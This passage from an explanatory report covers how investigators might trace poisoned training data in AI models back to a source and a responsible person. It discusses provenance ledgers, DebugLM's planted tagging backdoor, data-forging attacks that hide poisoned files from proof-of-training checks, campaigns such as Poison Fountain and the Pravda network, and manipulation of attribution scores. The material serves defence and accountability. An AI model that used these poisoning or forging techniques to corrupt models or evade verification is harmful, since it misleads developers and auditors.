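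A public match doesn't clear the bank completely. A malicious employee could post the function anonymously, wait a month and then import it. The hashes and version history would look the same as for an innocent copy, so investigators would need evidence of who controlled the public account.

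## Records and proofs of what a model was trained on

The accused bank could defend itself because it had kept a version history and could compare its file hashes with a public archive. A company that trains on billions of documents needs similar records for all of them, and it has to make those records while it builds the training set because much of the information disappears afterwards. If the company's own conduct is in question, it also has to convince outsiders that the records are true.

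### A record for one text

Suppose a programming tutorial on a public website recommends `verify=False`, and its publisher also sells the tutorial in a licensed archive. The developer of a coding assistant obtains both copies, keeps one and trains the assistant on it twice. The table uses invented values to show a record that would let an investigator follow the text.

| Field | Public copy | Licensed copy |
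|---|---|---|
| Address or supplier | Full web address of the tutorial | Name of the archive, article 48213 |
| Time of retrieval | 14 March 2026 | 2 February 2026, delivery 7 |
| Hash of the file as received | a41c… | 7be0… |
| Transformation | Web page to plain text, program version 2.1 | Archive format to plain text, program version 1.4 |
| Hash of the cleaned text | 93f2… | 93f2… |
| Deduplication | Dropped as a duplicate of the licensed copy | Kept |
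| Training steps | None | 41,207 and 88,310 |

The two files arrive in different formats, so their first hashes differ. Once the programs have removed the formatting, the texts and their hashes are identical, so an investigator who has the cleaned text can find both copies with a single search. Deduplication normally erases all trace of the public copy, but here the record shows that the website carried the same text and that only the archive's copy went into training.

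The record doesn't show where the insecure line came from. The archive's copy reached the developer first, but the website may have published the tutorial years earlier. If a language model had rewritten the text, the record would also have to include a hash of the new wording.

Storage isn't the main obstacle. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash for each text. Hashes for all 38.7 billion web documents that entered Olmo 3's deduplication would take about 1.2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The addresses and training steps would take several times as much space.

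### What a hash and a signature prove

Changing a single character of a file changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a file's hash matches the record, the investigator has exactly the file the record describes. The match doesn't show who wrote the file or whether it is poisoned.

A digital signature connects a hash to whoever holds a secret key. The archive uses its secret key to compute a signature for delivery 7, and anyone can check it with the archive's public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly these files. The archive would struggle to claim that the developer added `verify=False` after delivery, unless someone had stolen the key. But the archive may have signed thousands of articles without reading them, so its signature is not evidence that they are harmless.

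Even with hashes, a developer could rewrite its own record by deleting the row for an embarrassing file and recomputing everything else. To prevent this, the developer can publish a commitment to the record before any incident, as data owners do in Arc. A common method is a Merkle tree. A program hashes the files, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. With 80,020 files, the developer can later prove that a particular file was on the list by showing 17 other hashes, or 544 bytes, without revealing any other file.

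*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses a training ledger that includes a Merkle root computed only from document numbers. The ledger also commits to the starting and final models and chains its entries together, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. An auditor can check that nobody has altered the ledger, but according to the paper, these checks don't show that the training took place as described. If the document numbers aren't hashes of the text, someone could also replace the text behind a number without changing the root.

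### Training a model to report its sources

DebugLM, which Mo and colleagues published in March 2026, stores part of the record in the model itself. The developer gives each dataset a tag, which is a new symbol in the model's vocabulary. During training, the model sees every example in two forms. In the ordinary form, it learns to answer the prompt. In the debug form, a special marker comes before the prompt, and the model learns to give the same answer followed by the dataset's tag. Training minimises

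total loss = loss on ordinary answers + β × loss on answers with tags

where β sets how much the debug form counts. After training, a developer who puts the marker before a prompt gets an answer and a tag, while ordinary users see only the answer. In effect, the developer plants a useful backdoor with the marker as its trigger.

Mo and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on four datasets, including medical questions and facts about invented authors. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on a fifth dataset. On new questions, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time, averaged over the datasets. A separate classifier with about 1 billion parameters was right about 98% of the time. These datasets differ so much in subject that a program can usually tell them apart from the answers alone. Two vendors' collections of Python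 code would be much harder to tell apart.

DebugLM did better than the external methods on a multiple-choice test where each answer was a single letter. The comparison isn't quite even, because those methods had only the letter to match, while the model also had the question. DebugLM also did better when Mo and colleagues replaced the dataset tags with finer ones, including a tag for each of 199 invented authors.

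In another test, each question needed facts from two sources. The researchers generated ten answers per question and counted the trace as a success if both correct tags appeared among them, which happened more than 99% of the time. Extra, incorrect tags didn't lower this score, though each could lead an investigator to an innocent supplier.

The tags are less informative when two datasets share a text. Suppose the vendor's copy of the tutorial appears three times in training and the public copy once. The prompt and answer are the same each time, but the tags differ. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 75% to the vendor's tag and 25% to the public one. These probabilities reflect how often each tag appeared, not how much either source contributed to the insecure suggestion. If deduplication kept only one copy, the model would learn only that copy's tag. The tag also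 can't be more reliable than the developer's record of where the text came from.

Even a correct tag doesn't show that removing the dataset would change the answer. For a quick repair, though, a developer using DebugLM can put the marker and a dataset's tag before a prompt to make the model refuse questions related to that dataset. In the tests, the model refused these questions nearly every time and almost never refused others.

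Developers have to build DebugLM into a model during training, so it can't trace the behaviour of a model trained without it. Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags, so an outsider can't rely on the tags alone.

### Forging a training record

To convince an outsider of what a model was trained on, a developer can save checkpoints during training and record the batch used at each step. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batch and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the two match closely enough at every step, the record seems to show which data produced the model.

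Data forging can undermine this conclusion. Each training step depends on the average gradient over a batch, so a different batch with the same average gradient would lead to the same weights. A developer could therefore replace a batch containing a poisoned file with a clean batch in the training record and deny having used the file. It could also insert a vendor's file into the record to shift the blame to the vendor.

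Existing forgeries match the original gradients only approximately. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, because rounding on a graphics processor can vary even when everyone is honest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this honest variation and compared it with the errors from published forging methods. When the forger replaced a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest variation at two common levels of numerical precision, and about 100 times in the less precise bfloat16 format. A verifier who measures the honest variation first can therefore detect these forgeries.

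Hiding one poisoned file is easier than replacing a whole batch. If an attacker's 250 documents are scattered through a large training set, most will be in separate batches, so the forger has to replace only one example in each. Suliman and colleagues found that, in bfloat16 training, replacing one example in a batch of 100 produced errors as small as the honest variation, or about ten times as large. In other settings, the errors ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest variation, depending on the example and the stage of training.

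The errors were smallest for examples that the model already predicted well, which often include planted files late in training. A forger might therefore be able to hide the later uses of these files, but has to hide every use, including the early ones, when the gradients are larger.

Verifiers also have to choose how much error to allow. In one test, repeating a step on the same type of processor changed the weights by about 10⁻⁸, while using another type changed them by up to 10⁻⁶. A verifier who allows only 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest developer who used different hardware, but allowing 10⁻⁶ lets a forger's weights be off by 100 times as much. All these measurements come from models with fewer than 6 million weights, so the figures could be quite different for a large language model.

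It is still an open question whether anyone can forge a batch exactly. For a fully connected classifier, a simple type of neural network, Suliman and colleagues prove that two different single examples can't have the same gradient if each has one definite label. With larger batches, infinitely many exact forgeries exist if

*d* × *b* > *h* × (*d* + *b*)

where *d* is the number of inputs per example, *b* is the batch size and *h* is the width of the network's first hidden layer. For 32 images of 784 pixels and a layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact forgeries exist. But most of them contain impossible pixel values, which a verifier would reject immediately. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a valid one, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible. Their proofs don't cover the transformers that language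 models use.

### Fixing the data order before training

Developers can make forging much harder by giving up control over the order of the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the data itself should determine the seed for training:

seed = hash(hash of example 1, hash of example 2, …, a number chosen by the developer)

A public random-number generator turns this seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one file gives a new seed and an unrelated order, so a forger who replaces a poisoned file with a clean one would need to explain why the saved checkpoints match the old order. The seed also depends on a number the developer chooses, so the developer can train several times on the same data.

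After training, the developer gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier then makes four checks:

1. Recompute the seed and confirm that it gives the reported starting weights and data order.
2. Test what the model remembers at each checkpoint. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, so texts from a given stretch of training should show the largest improvement at the next checkpoint.
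3. Look for unusual jumps in the weights between checkpoints.
4. Retrain any suspicious stretches and a few random ones, then compare the weights.

The first two checks cost about 1.3% of the compute used for training, if the verifier tests 1% of the examples. Retraining costs extra.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 evenly spaced checkpoints. They then simulated a developer who joins the start of one run to the end of another to hide what data the final model was trained on. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from the first run.

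### How small an omission the checks can catch

The memory test works well when a developer claims to have used data that it left out. Choi and colleagues omitted 5%, 50% or 95% of the data between two checkpoints, and the test consistently distinguished even the 5% omission, the smallest they tried, from honest training. The test gives an upper limit on how much data is missing, so a suspicious result is only a reason to repeat the training between those checkpoints.

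A developer who wants to hide poisoned data instead leaves it off the declared list. The memory test can't detect this because the verifier doesn't have the hidden files. Retraining can detect it, and revealed an extra 5% of GitHub text in one stretch and an extra 50% of ordinary web text. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest addition in a few stretches and can't yet detect an inserted backdoor.

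The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments, at an average of 1,680 tokens each, would add 420,000 tokens, or less than 0.09% of the 491.5 million tokens between two of these checkpoints. The 5% addition was nearly 60 times larger. A dishonest developer could also leave out about as much declared text as they added, so that the weights change by a normal amount.

The checks are more useful when the developer is a victim of the attack and declares all its training data. Suppose its list includes the 250 documents and a vendor claims that the model never trained on them. The verifier could measure how much the model's memory of each document improved at the relevant checkpoint. If the documents had played no part in training at that point, about half should improve by more than the typical training example. The chance that 150 or more would do so by luck is about 1 in 1,000.

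Even then, the test would show only that the model had learned the text, perhaps from another source's copy or near-duplicate.

The verifier needs access to the private data and hardware that can repeat parts of the training. The method also requires all the data in advance, so it doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates new data as it trains. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes the same restriction and leaves to future research the related problem of proving that a model did not train on a particular example.

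### Proofs that keep the data private

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies this to training. The developer commits to a hash of every example and to a list of its sources and processing steps. For each training step, the developer proves that the batch came from the committed data and that the update followed the agreed procedure. The system combines these proofs into one short proof. To reduce computation, it covers only a small set of adjustable weights, such as those in LoRA.

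A proof of training data would be strong evidence of which files went into fine-tuning, but it would still be valid if a vendor had lied about where it got one of them.

Proving every step of a large training run is still impractical, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes per step for a small image network. At that speed, proving a run of 30,000 steps would take more than 300 days.

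Their alternative is a proof about the finished model. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses some texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to pass. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts those texts. The proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times count only the main operations.

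An auditor could use this to test whether the model favours `verify=False` after a suspected trigger, without seeing the weights. An unusually low loss on a suspect file would also suggest that the model had trained on it. But neither result would identify the file's supplier.

*ZKPROV* (2025) aims to prove that a model is tied to an authorised dataset while keeping the data secret. The proof doesn't cover how the model was trained. The method suits a hospital that wants to show it used only approved records, but it doesn't help if someone poisoned those records before approval.

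### What guidance and disclosure rules require

Official security guidance recommends keeping much of the record in the table. *AI Data Security* (2025) is joint advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends recording where data came from and how it moves through an AI system in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. It also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the new version.

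A company that did this for every document could look up the recorded supplier of each of 250 suspect files. To find out which copy the model learned from, the company would also need to log the training steps. But the guidance is voluntary and allows for companies needing to delete old material, which could remove evidence.

NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring a certificate that a dataset contains no known compromised data. A vendor could honestly sign one for a dataset with undiscovered poisoning.

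California's AB 2013 is legally binding but requires far less detail. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to the public have had to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the 12 required items, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data and how it processed them. The developer can give the number of data points as a range, so adding 250 documents to a collection of millions would probably not change the summary.

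The law was still in force in late November 2026, but xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was challenging it in court. xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March, a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case proceeds (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*). On 18 November, xAI asked an appeals court to reverse that decision. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court had published no ruling by 28 November. According to the same article, the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

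The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, published in July 2025, developers list their main datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, though smaller developers can list fewer domains. Poisoned comments on 250 little-known blogs could easily fall outside that list, and listing a domain wouldn't identify the page or the comment.

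An investigator could still use either summary to work out which suppliers to question. The investigator would need the developer's internal records to find the 250 documents, but the developer doesn't have to publish those records in either summary.

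## From a source to the person responsible

Suppose the developer's internal records are complete and lead from all 20 planted files to one repository, which belongs to a single account on a code-sharing site. The technical trace ends there. The account's owner may have written the `verify=False` files, maliciously or carelessly, but three other explanations remain:

- Someone else contributed the files and the owner accepted them. On a forum, a stranger can simply add a comment to an old discussion, as Krytyka Polityczna's *To głupsze, niż myślisz. Tak manipuluje się twoim chatbotem* points out.
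- An intruder uploaded the files from the owner's account.
- The owner copied the files from somewhere else without noticing the insecure line.

Other people hold most of the evidence that separates these explanations.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can get it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit history | Which account added the line, and when | Often anyone | Git, the usual tool for recording code changes, lets people enter any author name and date |
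| Login records | Whether the usual person was using the account | The platform; outsiders usually need a court order | Shared networks and services that hide a user's location |
| Registration and hosting records | Who paid for a website and controlled it | Registrars and hosting companies; the public part often omits names | False names, resellers, stolen cards |
| Posting times | Working hours, and perhaps a time zone | Often anyone | Scheduled posts, altered clocks |
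| Shared infrastructure | Whether several sites have one operator | Partly public | Unrelated customers of one hosting company |
| Writing style | Whether one person probably wrote several texts | Anyone with enough samples | Imitation, translation, rewriting by a language model |

A company can read the public items itself. To get the rest, it has to persuade the platform, involve the police or sue. In the United States, it can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to identify the account holder. Platforms delete old logs, so if the company spends months tracing the training data, the login records may be gone.

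Even strong evidence may not settle whether an account's owner or an intruder made an upload. Suppose a login from an unfamiliar country came just before the upload, and that such logins precede 40% of uploads by intruders but only 2% of uploads by owners, who sometimes travel. The login is then 20 times as likely if the uploader was an intruder. If investigators had put the odds of an intruder at 1 to 19 (5%) beforehand, the odds are now 20 to 19 (about 51%). These figures are invented, but real investigators have to weigh evidence in the same way, usually without knowing the percentages.

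### Levels of confidence

People who investigate cyberattacks have dealt with this problem for longer. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in its 2018 guide to cyber attribution, separates three findings: where an operation came from, which device or online persona carried it out, and which person or organisation directed it. The guide describes the last as often the hardest. It also defines three levels of confidence:

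- **High:** the evidence is beyond a reasonable doubt, and no reasonable alternative remains.
- **Moderate:** the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for any alternative is only circumstantial.
- **Low:** more than half of the evidence points one way, but significant gaps remain.

An investigator should give a separate confidence level for each finding. The platform's logs could justify high confidence that the account uploaded the files, but only low confidence that its owner did. In a 2015 article on attributing cyberattacks, Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan also treat attribution as a matter of degree, and argue that its quality depends on investigators' skill and the time they spend.

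The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux, shows that investigators can trace malicious code to an account without learning who was behind it. A programmer investigating slow logins discovered the backdoor in 2024. The project's public history showed that it came from an account named Jia Tan, which had contributed useful work for about two years before planting the malicious code. Nobody publicly identified the person or group behind the account in the year that followed. Most of the account's timestamps suggested one time zone and a few suggested another, which could mean that someone faked the time zone or had just travelled.

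Attackers also plant evidence against others. The malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a fragment that matched the work of a group linked to North Korea. Researchers at Kaspersky, a security company, found that the fragment didn't fit the rest of the program and concluded that someone had forged it. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Someone who poisons training data could frame another programmer much more easily, for instance by copying that programmer's style or entering their name as the author in Git.

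### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Russian material in many languages. Commentators often cite it as a case of "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with near-identical disinformation to influence AI answers. This charge combines three claims, some much better supported than others.

The first concerns who runs the sites. In February 2024, VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, described 193 of them that shared technical features such as server addresses and page structure. It then publicly named TigerWeb, a web company in Crimea, as involved in creating the network. The agency has investigative powers, and its attribution rests on shared infrastructure that is hard to explain by chance. This evidence supports the claim that TigerWeb helped build the sites much better than it supports any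 claim about who in the Russian state, if anyone, gives the orders.

The operator also isn't usually the author, since the sites mostly republish posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official bodies. Even if investigators traced a chatbot's false statement to a Pravda page, they would still have to find out who wrote the original.

The second claim is that chatbots repeat the network's stories. Forsal's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* quotes Mateusz Łabuz, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, who says popular models did so in as many as 33% of cases around the turn of 2025. He cites NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread, and some of its questions were leading or openly malicious. The 33% therefore applies to questions chosen to bring these stories out,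 and ordinary users would see them much less often.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported much lower figures in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* in 2025. They found that about 5% of the answers from four chatbots repeated disinformation and about 8% referred to Pravda sites. They suggest that chatbots use these sites mainly when reliable sources have published little on a subject. The two studies used different questions and different chatbots, so neither result refutes the other.

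The third claim, that the stories entered the models through training, has the weakest support. In NewsGuard's test, 56 of 450 answers linked directly to Pravda articles. A link usually means the chatbot found the page by searching the web while answering. That is a serious fault, but the company can fix it by blocking the sites, and the model's weights may be unaffected.

An auditor could test the training route by switching off the search function and asking again. If the model still repeated the story, the auditor could put the same question to a version whose training ended before the story appeared. If only the newer version repeated it, that would be good evidence that the model had learned the story in training. This wouldn't identify Pravda as the source, because the Telegram channel and the news agency had published the same text, and an auditor can't tell from the weights which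 of several exact copies a model learned from.

### Poison Fountain

In the Pravda case, investigators had to uncover the operator. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, openly states its aim on its website, according to Futurism: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It offers website owners links that they can hide in their pages for crawlers to follow. The links lead to poisoned data, mostly code with logic errors and other bugs.

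The statement is strong evidence of the campaign's purpose, but it doesn't name anybody. One anonymous source told The Register, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. A company that interrogated its own staff on that basis would be relying on a single unverified remark.

Suppose a coding assistant suggests faulty code and a company suspects Poison Fountain. At least three groups could be involved. The organisers made the data, many site owners spread it, and others may have copied the faulty code into ordinary repositories without knowing where it came from.

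A site owner's part would be fairly easy to prove if an archived copy of the page contains the hidden link. Hiding a link takes deliberate effort, so finding one would cast suspicion on the owner, although an intruder or a hired web designer could also have added it. It is harder to show that this particular site led a crawler to the data. A crawler that follows the link to the campaign's server normally records the address of the data, but may not record the page that linked to it. If hundreds of sites carry the same link, any of them could have led the crawler there, and several might well have.

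Tying the flaw to the campaign is harder still. The campaign promises a "practically endless stream" of data, so investigators may not find an exact match for what a crawler received months earlier. Logic errors are also common in code that nobody poisoned. Investigators would need logs of the crawler's visits to the campaign's server, records showing that the files survived filtering, and a retraining test in which the flaw disappeared when those files were removed.

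So far, the public evidence supports attributing the intention to the organisers and, where the hidden link survives, a contribution to particular site owners, but it doesn't support attributing a flaw in any named model to either group. Futurism noted in January that it was unclear how many sites would take part or how easily companies would filter the data out. In August, TechRadar's *The poison AI movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* made a similar point about such campaigns in general, since AI companies clean and review their data long before a model learns from it.

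### No confirmed case, and some near misses

There appears to be no publicly documented incident in which investigators traced a flaw in a deployed model back through its training data to a named person or organisation. Companies may have done so privately and would have reasons not to disclose it. Each public case lacks at least one of these elements.

The closest case involves DuckDuckGo, a search engine. In June 2026, its AI-written summary falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies after J.D. Vance infected him. According to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), the story came from r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum with about 34,000 members that exists to mislead AI systems. Its moderator told the magazine that he created it because he hates generative AI. This identifies a source and a motive, but the moderator is anonymous and didn't necessarily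 write every post. The summary drew on Reddit posts and a fake local news site that the search engine had retrieved, so the incident isn't evidence about training.

The same forum invented "Dr. Poi Sonai", whose name sounds like "Dr. Poison AI". Google's AI summary then described him as a fictional internet joke and gave details of the supposed meme. An invented name is easy to trace because the text can hardly have come from anywhere else, whereas `verify=False` appears in too much code to be traced this way.

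Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* recounts another case, in which a named author confessed. A journalist published an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. Despite the title, that speed suggests the chatbots found the article through live search rather than training, since developers don't normally collect a page, train a large model on it and release the result in a day.

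In 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern and sued him for allegedly interfering with the training of a research model. The company said its commercial products were unaffected. The alleged interference was with the training process itself, so it would be model poisoning. The suspect worked for the company and used its machines, and a company has far better records of such a person than of a stranger who posts a file on the web.

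### Scores that contributors can influence

Vendors and participants can influence the attribution scores used against them. This matters because direct evidence about actors is so scarce that it is tempting to rely on those scores instead.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, studied a developer who pays data suppliers according to how often their examples rank among the 100 most influential for a test case. One supplier, who provided about 1% of the training images, made changes too small for a person to notice. In the largest increase, the supplier's share of the top 100 places rose from 0.98% to 6.31%. Across all the tests, which used small image and text models, the share rose to between 1.85 and 6.4 times its original value.

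Random changes of the same size had little effect in two of three comparisons and raised the share by about a third in the other. The gains therefore came mostly from deliberate manipulation, which the supplier could do without seeing anyone else's data.

The problem remains when several participants share the training. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* tested ten participants who trained an image classifier together. The participant with the lowest score manipulated its contribution and rose from tenth place to between second and seventh, depending on the dataset and model. In the largest jump, its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. In the example the paper illustrates, most of the honest participants' shares fell. A standard defence, which discards updates that look unusual, found the manipulator less often than random guessing would have.

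According to the paper, the attack preserves the model's accuracy. In the nine main tests, the change in accuracy ranged from a gain of 7 percentage points to a loss of more than 4, so an operator might notice the largest losses.

Lowering someone else's score seems to be harder. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, did this among five participants, but their attacker needed part of the server's test data and had to see the others' updates before the server combined them. The attacker's own score fell by more than the victim's. Repeating the attack over many rounds also damaged the model so badly that simple monitoring would reveal the attack.

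Scores can mislead even when nobody cheats. In another experiment, Pejo and colleagues randomly reassigned the labels on about three quarters of one participant's images. Under ordinary averaging, that participant's Shapley-based score was 0.218, while a participant with all correct labels scored 0.203. The error margins were about 0.03 each, so the scores couldn't be used to distinguish good data from mostly scrambled data. The way the server combines the updates also affected some scores, so a participant's apparent contribution depends partly on a choice the server's operator makes.

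All three studies measured credit for making a model more accurate, whereas an investigator wants to assign blame for a bad output. None of them tested whether a poisoner could hide a backdoor from the scores or shift the blame for it to a rival, so their figures don't directly apply to blame. They do show that a high contribution score can't prove the good faith of a vendor accused of poisoning, because the vendor may have inflated it.

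I would check a score that a contributor could have influenced, much as I would check a statement from that contributor. The developer can keep the original data or updates, let an outside expert recalculate the scores with a method that the contributors didn't know in advance, and retrain the model without the suspect's data. A score can still help decide whose records to request first.

### How an accusation goes wrong

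Errors accumulate along the trace. As the calculation for CodeTracer showed, a flagged file may have only a 43% chance of being planted. Suppose the records then name the right copy 90% of the time, and the account's owner uploaded the file personally in 80% of such cases. The chance that the owner of a flagged file planted it is

0.43 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.31

An investigator who blamed the owner of every flagged file would be wrong about 70% of the time, even though no step after the first looks especially weak.

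Several flagged files from one account are stronger evidence of malice than a single file, but a careless programmer can also have many files flagged, as can a careless contributor to a vendor's image dataset. Hidden triggers or disguised code would be much better evidence than the number of files.

Investigators can usually warn others without naming anyone. Other companies need the addresses and hashes of the bad files to remove them, but not the name of the account's owner. Meanwhile, the investigators can ask the owner for an explanation and ask the platform to preserve its logs. If they publish a name, they should say which finding supports the identification, how confident they are and which alternatives they have ruled out. A programmer who loses a job over a false accusation may not get it back after a correction, and may sue for defamation.

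### Intent and liability

Proving that a person's file caused the flaw doesn't prove that the person meant to cause it or is liable for it. Wilkowski (2026) observes in *AI poisoning* that a common definition of the term leaves out motive, and that the motive need not be criminal. Artists alter their images to protect them from AI training, and marketers plant praise for their brands in forum discussions. A criminal may use the same methods, so the planted text often won't show which kind of person wrote it.

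Criminal law generally requires a particular state of mind. Under one central provision of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must prove that someone knowingly transmitted a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damaged a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. A person who carelessly wrote a programming tutorial wouldn't violate this provision, because they didn't intend any damage.

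A deliberate poisoner might also argue that she didn't transmit the text to the developer's computer, because she put it on her own website and the developer's crawler collected it. She might also argue that a model that has learned unwanted behavior isn't damaged. Courts don't appear to have settled either question.

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act covers more states of mind. Section 3 applies to someone who knowingly commits an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair a program or the reliability of data, or being reckless about doing so. The person needn't have a particular computer in mind, which would matter for a campaign aimed at AI models in general. Prosecutors would still have to show that the act was unauthorised, and a defendant could reply that the company chose to take the text.

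Poison Fountain's published aim would help prosecutors prove intent under either law, once they had identified an organiser and a damaged system. It is weaker evidence against a site owner, who may have added the link as a protest without expecting it to work. The Pravda network's operators may intend to spread propaganda, but that isn't the same as intending to impair a computer.

Civil claims don't always depend on intent. If a vendor promised in its contract to supply data free of malicious code, it may owe compensation even if someone deceived it. Without a contract, the company would usually have to prove negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a resulting loss that the law compensates. A volunteer who shares code will often have a good defence, since open-source licences commonly offer it "as is" and disclaim liability. In the United States, section 230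 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects website owners from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. The owner of a blog with a poisoned comment would therefore want to prove that someone else wrote the comment.

The required certainty differs too. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while most civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Evidence that supports moderate confidence might therefore win a lawsuit against a vendor but fail to convict anyone. An intelligence agency's high confidence may not help in either court if the agency won't disclose its evidence. A judgment against an operator in Crimea would also be very hard to enforce.
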